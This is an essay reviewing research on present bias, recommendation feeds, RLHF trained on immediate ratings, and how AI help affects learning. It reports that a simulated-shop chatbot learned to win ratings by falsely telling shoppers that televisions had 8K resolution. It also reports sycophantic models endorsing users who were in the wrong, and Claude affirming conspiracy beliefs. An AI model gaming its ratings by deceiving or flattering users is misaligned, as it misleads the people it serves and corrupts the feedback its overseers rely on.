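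The trial didn't change the feeds, so it can't show how much recommendations contribute to the excess use. It also predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may be more tempting. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues argue that courts and regulators need to distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance to go without it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to set aside more time for the app. Little research so far distinguishes the two.

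### What users say about the posts they see

Milli and colleagues' study is more directly about ranking. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, without knowing which list it came from.

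Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Clicks were therefore some guide to what users wanted, but on politics, following them gave people less of what they asked for than showing the newest tweets would have.

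Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by the answers given. The new lists contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other side. Tweets attacking the user's opponents were about as common as before. A pool of 20 tweets could hardly have included many civil ones from the other side, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. But it might also find that people, on reflection, like seeing their opponents attacked.

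Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with people's broader values. They asked 715 American users about values such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

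Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies showed little such pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't fit theirs. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to a post because it infuriates her, the system may show her more like it. This failure would differ from the one in the two-system model, because she may reply without wanting, even momentarily, to see such posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation with an experiment, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people.

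### Recommending what people would ideally choose

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based either on what people actually preferred or on what they would ideally prefer. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideals drew somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more inclined to say their time had been well spent.

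This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes a responsive AI could serve people's aims, since it suggests a system can learn something useful by asking about ideals. The clicks also moved in the direction the two-system model would predict if the ordinary recommendations were more moreish. But people can feel their time was well spent without getting closer to a long-run aim. Ruth might feel that way after an evening watching excellent chess lessons, yet play no better because she didn't work through the positions herself.

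## Chatbots trained on approval given in the moment

A video feed learns mostly from what Ruth watches, while the assistant on her phone has learned partly from people who compared its answers and said which they liked better. This should be an improvement, because comparing two answers takes more thought than clicking on a video. But people usually give these ratings soon after reading the answers, before anyone has lived with the consequences.

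### From ratings to answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually to imitate examples of good answers. After that, many use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers use a large number of these comparisons to train a second model, called a *preference model*, which gives any answer a score.
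3. The chatbot answers new prompts, the preference model scores its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores normally represent the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to another. If two answers score s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that she prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

When two replies have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first to the second. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Suppose raters see one of Ruth's chess positions with two replies. One gives the best move and explains it, while the other gives a hint and suggests looking for five more minutes. If 73% of raters prefer the full solution, the preference model learns to score it about a point higher, and the chatbot learns to give solutions without anyone checking whether Ruth plays better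 six months later.

As Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, this method works well when people can judge success at once, for example by running a piece of code. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain what goes wrong when they can't. They define the real value of a conversation to the user by what happens to her afterwards:

U = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …

where each g is what she gains at a later step and γ discounts the more distant ones. A rater at the end of the conversation can't observe U, so she has to rate what she expects it to be. Her expectation depends on what she believes, and the chatbot has just influenced that. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating either by making the outcome better or by making her too optimistic about it.

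### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution. The researchers scored each outcome by its *utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

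Language models played the shoppers and the raters during training. When they rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose as training went on, but utility fell below zero, meaning that the shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers' remedy, *hindsight simulation*, adds a step before the rating. The simulated shopper decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as her discovering that the television isn't 8K. The rater sees this outcome before comparing conversations, so a false promise no longer earns a good rating. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told her.

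Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated their satisfaction again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
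| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one of them served people far worse. The shoppers were unhappy because they had lacked information, not because of present bias, since they wanted the same kind of television before and after buying one. They also could not check what the chatbot told them, though real shoppers often can.

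*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday chatbot use. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations about topics such as homework, shopping and travel. If they later viewed an e-mail on a similar subject, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

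In 40 of the 71 cases, participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer, lowering it 32 times and raising it 8 times. They lowered their rating of its accuracy 20 times and raised it 3 times. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.045).

Interviews suggest that new information caused some of these changes. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described to her, then learned that it had been repealed. Another raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

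The study is too small to show how often people change their minds, and more than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. A related e-mail doesn't prove that someone acted on the chatbot's advice. Everyone who rated answers a second time had such a prompt, so some of the decline may have come from the questions. One participant said answering them repeatedly had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

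### Flattery

People can also rate an answer highly because it takes their side. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with users too readily *sycophancy*. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

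Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed were about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

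Participants didn't seem to notice the bias either. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they considered the flattering and critical chatbots equally objective. This may be partly because chatbots seldom say outright that the user is right, and instead endorse them in neutral, academic-sounding language.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as mild approval. Nobody could know who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in disputes that Reddit readers had already judged against them. The effect on how right participants felt was even larger in those experiments.

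None of the experiments included a second rating of the chatbot weeks later. They are good evidence that people reward flattery in immediate ratings, but they don't show that people later regret having been flattered, and some may go on enjoying it.

### Approval of conversations that could do harm

The largest study of this problem in real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values.

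A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers used a language model to rate each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user, on a scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings they checked were within one level of those given by human raters.

In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of elaborate conspiracies. In others, it called users' partners "toxic" or wrote messages for users to send word for word. Anthropic estimates that severe potential occurs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

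To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For beliefs, value judgements and actions alike, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall.

Approval fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These ratings don't establish that people approve at first and change their minds once they have acted, because the researchers compared different conversations instead of asking the same people to rate one conversation twice. They also identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, which made low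 ratings likely.

Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept giving above-baseline ratings. Asking them again a month later might not help, since people who still believe in a conspiracy have no reason to regret talking about it.

High ratings would matter less if developers' training methods filtered out their effects. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the samples grew, so the preference model did not noticeably encourage such answers, but it did not discourage them either. A language model classified the answers, sometimes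 in apparently arbitrary ways, which may have hidden a small effect.

The study provides little evidence about cases like Ruth's. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to understand her situation or act on her values. They also class help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless. And because they looked at each conversation separately, they would probably judge a request for the best move harmless even on the hundredth evening she asked.

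### Deference and present bias

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may also be high because people like to defer. Users in these conversations often asked what they should do or say, and rarely objected to the answer. Someone who hates writing difficult messages might be glad to hand the job over, and still be glad a year later. If so, what she wants in the moment matches what she wants on reflection, and a chatbot that refused to help would frustrate both wishes. The users who expressed regret evidently didn't feel this way. They were a tiny minority, but others may have had regrets they never mentioned to a chatbot.

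None of these studies measures present bias. To measure it, researchers could ask Ruth to choose between hints and full solutions, once in advance for next Tuesday and again on Tuesday night, much as Read and van Leeuwen did with snacks. They would first have to tell her how much each kind of help was likely to improve her chess. If she chose hints in advance but solutions on the night, present bias would be a good explanation. If she chose solutions both times, she would seem to have a stable preference for being told the answer.

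Present bias could still affect the ratings that people give. With a β of 0.7, Ruth's practice session was worth less than nothing to her on the evening itself. If she has to rate a hint before doing the work, she will prefer a solution that spares her the effort, even if she learns nothing from it. But developers often pay other people to compare answers, and those raters don't have to do the work that a hint leaves to Ruth. Present bias should therefore influence a user's thumbs up more than a paid rater's comparison, though this has yet to be tested.

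A rating given after the benefit has arrived should be free of this bias, because the effort and the benefit are both in the past and Ruth would give the benefit its full weight. But delay could introduce the opposite error if she has forgotten how hard the work was. Suppose a session took 6 units of effort and brought only 4 of benefit, so she should have skipped it. If she later remembers only half the effort, she will value the session at 4 − 3 = 1 and approve of it.

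### Written rules and their limits

Sharma and colleagues explain that many developers now supplement ratings with training examples created from documents that describe how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, although human feedback is still central. In the February 2025 Model Spec, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI told the assistant not to say yes to everything and said it could "politely push back" if a request ran "counter to the user's best interests". OpenAI has also said that its models should help users make their own best decisions, without steering them towards an agenda.

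These principles can conflict in Ruth's case. On Tuesday, pushing back would serve the aim she stated on Sunday, but respecting her decision would mean giving her the answer. The assistant also needs to know her aim to push back for the right reason, since someone who asks for the best move may be studying or just curious about a game on television.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that training remains short-sighted despite such rules. They object that RLHF depends on on-the-spot judgements of single answers. Training a model to follow written principles makes it less dependent on ratings, but they say this method also generally considers one output at a time. A chatbot could then follow a rule about long-term interests in every answer without anyone knowing how the answers together had affected the user.

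Denton and colleagues also warn against replacing approval with a measure that only looks more far-sighted. Some recommendation feeds moved from counting clicks to counting how many people keep coming back, a measure that can also reward compulsive use. Their paper is an argument based on other people's research and doesn't test how any particular company trains its models. But Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic while conceding that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

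Training on long-run outcomes is difficult even for a developer that wants to do it. Anderson and colleagues call the obstacle a problem of *credit assignment*. If Ruth improves after six months and 500 exchanges with her assistant, the developer can't tell from her progress which answers helped, or whether a good teacher at her club was responsible. Immediate ratings are much easier to train on because they are plentiful and each applies to a particular answer or conversation. Denton and colleagues add that the results of long studies usually arrive too late to influence the model that people were using.

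Someone also has to decide which outcomes are good for the user. Denton and colleagues accept that this could become paternalistic, since people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using signs such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would have to give its reasons for pushing back, and the user could overrule it.

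With such a mode, Ruth could tell her assistant on Sunday that she wanted a coach, so it would no longer have to guess her aim from a single request. This would be only a soft commitment, because she could still overrule the coach at nine on Tuesday.

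## On-demand AI help and the aim of learning

Learning is a good area for studying how people use on-demand help. A student's aim is usually clear, she asks for help one problem at a time, and researchers can later take the help away and test her. Many students fall short of their study plans even without AI, so the useful comparison is between students with an assistant and similar students with none or a different kind.

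### A button that reveals the best move

One experiment closely resembles Ruth's evenings. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess club members 12 weeks of online training at home. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the members had all trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

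*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a platform on which players faced a chess engine set to their own level. At critical positions, an alert indicated that there was an optimal move but didn't reveal it. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found the optimal move or showed it to them and explained it. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the optimal move on demand. Everything else was the same for both groups.

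By the end, players with the AI help button had improved by 30% and players without it by 64%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. During the training games, the players with the button did better at first, but the others eventually caught up, although they had to find every move themselves.

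Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by week 12, or once every three to four moves. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made the games feel less rewarding. Less practice probably explains only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut a gain of 64% to 49%, still well above 30%.

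The losses came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about very easy positions, or ones far too hard, made little difference. Players decided when to ask for help, so this finding is less secure than the comparison between the two groups. But it suggests that Ruth loses little by looking up the puzzles that are far beyond her.

The players with the button still learned something. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, though those members may have been less keen. So the experiment measured the harm of adding the button, and the AI trainer itself was probably useful.

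### Knowing about the harm and pressing anyway

In interviews, players said they understood that relying on the button would hurt their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. INSEAD Knowledge concludes that they weren't naive about the risks of AI. They could still have been naive in the economists' sense, because a player can know that each press makes him learn less and wrongly expect to press less next week. To measure this, researchers would have to ask players in week 1 how often they expected to press the button in week 12. Many would probably have guessed too low, because the players began with some restraint and then used the button more and more.

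Perfect self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily have stopped them either, since a sophisticated person can be just as present-biased as a naïve one. Sophisticated people should differ from naïve ones in what they choose beforehand. When the researchers asked players with the button what kind of training they would want in future, 40% chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer thinks these players wanted to avoid the temptation. If so, some of them would have given up the automatic alerts as well to be rid of the button. The choice was hypothetical, though, so they gave up nothing by making it.

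A constant β should produce lapses at a roughly constant rate, so present bias doesn't explain why the requests doubled. Habit is one possible reason, as in the social media trial by Allcott and colleagues. Another, suggested by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, is that people who get used to answers within seconds may come to expect tasks to be that quick, so working alone feels like more work than it used to.

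In the beta–delta model, a button does Ruth no harm if she never presses it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a model in which an unpressed button can harm her, because resisting temptation itself lowers her payoff. In a simple case, the loss is the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff she chooses. Suppose a casual game of chess is worth 0.4 to Ruth now, while studying is worth nothing now and 0.6 later. Resisting the game reduces the value of studying by 0.4² = 0.16, to 0.44. This is still more than 0.4, so she studies.

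Now suppose she has an assistant whose answers would be worth 0.8 to her in the moment, but she refuses to use it. Resisting it in order to study takes 0.8² = 0.64 in self-control, so studying is worth −0.04. Resisting it while playing the casual game takes only (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16, so the game is worth 0.24 and she plays it. The assistant has led her to stop studying even though she didn't use it, so someone in her position has a good reason to want it removed altogether.

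In this model, AI can also lead people to acquire a skill. It tempts only people whose own work is worse than the AI's, so they can escape the temptation by becoming skilled. But chess engines are better than any human player, so Ruth can't escape it by improving at chess.

### School mathematics and fractions

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. They had a lesson, practised with or without AI, and then took a test with no help.

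KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17% lower on the test. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints without giving away answers, solved 127% more practice problems and scored about the same on the test as students without AI.

Unlike the chess players, these students seem to have misjudged how AI affected their learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used it, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how well they were learning. A student who has just got a page of problems right with AI's help may think she has mastered the method and see no reason to limit her use of AI. Her mistake is closer to the error of measurement that Socrates described than to akrasia. Correcting it might help her, though knowing the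 effect on their learning didn't restrain the chess players.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI help also makes people give up sooner. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

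That comparison is flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, the analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, screened everyone with three easy problems before the AI appeared. The AI group solved 71% of problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap than in the first experiment but still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a smaller third experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group solved fewer questions (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%). The evidence is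 fairly consistent that people do worse once the AI is gone, but mixed on whether they give up more easily.

The researchers tested everyone straight after removing the AI, so the effect may not last. People also received the same pay however many problems they solved. A commenter on Glessmer's article points out that the flat pay encouraged them to finish quickly, and that losing the AI without warning might annoy anyone.

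### Trials in which AI helped people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students could use any AI tool in half the sessions and none in the other half. They all then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

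Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The first test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. The essays they wrote without AI in the second session were also clearer and more relevant. With AI, students spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. AI seems to have done some of the drafting, which left them more time for the material on the test.

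In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could question an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait did not do significantly better than the text-only group, although the researchers had predicted that the wait would help. The two tutor groups differed by 0.21 standard deviations, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.066).

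Students in these two trials worked under supervision, took a test within the hour and earned more if they did well, so they benefited from learning almost immediately, whereas Ruth has to wait months. The trials are good evidence that AI can explain things well, but they provide little evidence about self-control over a long period. Even so, the Berlin students who gained most from the tutor were those who reported that they seldom procrastinated and had little interest in distractions, as well as those who knew least at the start.

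In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) reports two trials run over a term with about 300 econometrics students in Chile. All of them could use a chatbot he had built from the course materials. Before the midterm exam, he sent a random third of the students three emails encouraging them to try it. Their use of the chatbot rose by 11 percentage points, but their marks hardly changed.

Before the final exam, he sent a newly drawn half of the students three emails about how to use it. The emails told them to ask for explanations one step at a time, practice questions, and help finding mistakes in their own reasoning (J-PAL, *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*). These students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, and their pass rate rose by about 13 percentage points from 65%. All of the measurable gain came from open questions that required reasoning, with none from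 multiple choice.

The emails also raised use of the chatbot by 11 points, but the same increase had not improved midterm scores, so the advice probably mattered more. It is less clear how the advice worked. Self-reported heavy use of the chatbot as a tutor rose by only 10 points, from 62%, which is a small change to account for the whole gain. The emails may also have led some students to study differently away from the chatbot.

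### Answers and explanations

These results conflict less once we look at what students got from the AI. Liu and colleagues asked people in their second experiment how they had mainly used it:

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
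| Control group, no AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and those who asked for answers did worse. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who ignored the AI (third row) practised alone, as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. They must have been more able or more determined to begin with, or else lucky. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

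Contractor and Reyes face this problem too. They classed 49% of their AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them. The first group kept their gains a week later, while the second group's essays improved only temporarily. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect of AI on learning in two laboratory experiments, though further analysis suggested that the effect depended on whether students used AI in place of their own studying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, warns that stronger or more motivated students may simply be the ones who ask for explanations.

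The Turkish trial avoids the problem, because the researchers decided at random who got hints and who got a chatbot that would give answers. Withholding answers removed the harm, but the hints didn't raise test scores above those of students who worked alone. The Chilean emails were also assigned at random, and they did raise scores. Together, these two trials are good evidence that results depend on the kind of help students get, not only on the kind of student.

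The task also matters. The Berlin students had to understand a chapter, which the tutor couldn't do for them, but a student can take the answer to a maths problem or a chess position without doing any of the thinking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which later skill depended less on how often people asked the AI than on how much reasoning they did themselves.

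### Who decides when help comes

INSEAD Knowledge concludes that learners shouldn't have unlimited control over help, and that the system should decide when to offer it. The chess experiment only partly supports this, because the button both let players choose when to get help and gave them the move itself, which the alerts never did before players had tried to find it. A button that offered only a hint might have done little harm, and researchers would need a third group with such a button to separate the two effects.

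The Berlin trial is evidence against the idea that giving learners control over when they get help is harmful in itself. Students who could consult the tutor at any time used it a little at first and gradually more, while those who had to wait sent it a burst of long questions as soon as it became available. A fixed wait is not timed to when someone is stuck, whereas the chess alerts appeared at the positions where thinking was most useful.

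Knowledge at Wharton describes milder restrictions that the chess experiment didn't test, such as a 30-second delay before each hint or a limit on requests per session. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked the AI more often when requests were cheaper, so a small delay would probably reduce requests. Ruth would do well to apply any delay to each puzzle, as in her own ten-minute rule, and to let the assistant answer questions about what a term means or why a move failed.

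### Study modes

Some chatbots now have a setting for people who want to learn. ChatGPT's *study mode* asks questions, explains things in steps and checks what the user has understood. A student can turn it on from a menu. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, she can turn it off in a desktop browser by pressing Backspace. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT study mode*, presents easy switching mid-conversation as an advantage. Easy switching helps a student whose needs change, but it also makes study mode a very soft commitment.

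Parents can schedule "study hours" during which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode, though existing conversations are exempt. Some schools and universities can require study mode for ordinary chats. OpenAI's instructions mention no lock that an adult like Ruth could set for herself.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on how often students turn study mode on, or how soon they turn it off. Such figures would show whether people who ask for a coach at the start of an evening still want one an hour later. Some related evidence comes from *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), which explains that students can get round a tutoring chatbot's questions by rephrasing their request or asking more directly for the answer. A student can therefore abandon study mode in practice without switching it off. She may have good reason to if she has been stuck for hours and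 needs the answer to get any further.

Without such a mode, students rarely get less than a full explanation. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students on a university course and found that more than 95% either explained the material or solved the problem. The amount of help in the replies added little to predictions of exam results that already used the students' earlier marks and their behaviour in the conversations.

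OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. Those with access to it scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used search engines and videos without AI. There was no clear difference on a neuroscience exam, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether students learn more with study mode on than off.

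### Whether the learner wanted the skill

A lower test score is a failure by the student's own standards only if she wanted to learn. Many of the people Liu and colleagues paid to solve fraction problems may not have wanted to get better at them. Someone who doesn't want to improve and takes the AI's answer gets what she wants, and still wants it on reflection.

Homework is a less clear case, because students may want the grade, the knowledge or both. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, a drop of 18% to 24%, took about two years to appear. These estimates rely on students' own reports of when they started using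 AI, and assume that they would otherwise have progressed like students who hadn't started yet. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning program, and also found that generative AI had reduced study time and learning. Neither set of records can show which students wanted to learn the material and which only wanted to finish.

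Hale (2026), in *Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked*, reports that many students feel pressure to use AI and would ban it if they could. But a ban would also bind their classmates, so a student who could easily resist AI might still want one to avoid competing with people who use it.

The chess players are the best evidence about people who want the skill, since they had kept up a demanding hobby for at least a year. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost much less from having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones. Hours of past practice may reflect self-discipline as much as desire, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two protected them. Even the most motivated players learned less with the button than they would have without it.

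## What the record predicts for people served by a responsive AI

The chess players wanted to get better, and the button gave them the help they asked for. An optimist might blame the button's design, arguing that wanting to improve is itself a preference, so an AI good enough at satisfying preferences would satisfy that one too.

### Two arguments about the desire to improve

The hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

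1. People want to become better than they are, for instance more skilled or more disciplined.
2. An AI that satisfies people's preferences will satisfy this one along with the rest.
3. So such an AI will help people improve.

The pessimistic reply accepts that the desire is sincere, but doubts that people act on it:

4. The desire to improve seldom wins at the moment of choice.
5. A responsive AI learns from those moments what to do for people.
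6. So such an AI will serve people's stated aims poorly.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives some idea of how common the desire to become better is. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Software sorted the answers by each person's main hope. About a fifth mainly hoped to become better in some way, 13.7% through personal transformation and 8.4% through learning. About a third mainly wanted more time, money or mental space.

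A fifth is probably too low an estimate of how many people want to improve, because someone who most wants to leave work on time may also want to learn Spanish. But "personal transformation" included companionship, and 5% of that group hoped for a romantic relationship with an AI. Everyone interviewed also already used Claude. So the first premise seems true of many people, but improvement is not the main thing most of them want from AI.

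The second premise is ambiguous, because "preferences" could mean what people choose or what they would endorse. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay about superintelligent AI from If Anyone Builds It, describes a system that fulfils "all of our apparent preferences", including spiteful ones people might have outgrown. It contrasts this with an AI that pursues what people would be trying to do if they were wiser and "were more who they wished to be". The hopeful argument needs an AI that takes account of who people wish to be, and clicks and ratings carry little information about that.

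*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. Ruth's wish to be keen on studying is one of the commitments. At nine o'clock she can tap for a hint or the best move, but she can't make herself keener on studying that way.

The reply's "seldom" is too strong, since people in Sheeran's review carried out about half of their intentions, and present bias of average strength stops only plans that were barely worth making. More accurately, people often fail to act on their desire to improve when the effort is immediate and something easier is within reach.

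The fifth premise fits recommendation feeds well, but it fits chatbots only partly, because developers also train them to follow written principles. Companies could do more to support users' long-run aims, but they may have little reason to. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less. They also searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to users' thinking and mental health. A keyword search will miss some papers, but the topic is almost certainly neglected.

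Both arguments leave out that an AI also changes how hard it is for people to do what they mean to do, and how pleasant it is to do something else. They treat the AI only as a servant that reads people's preferences more or less accurately.

### One model, two outcomes

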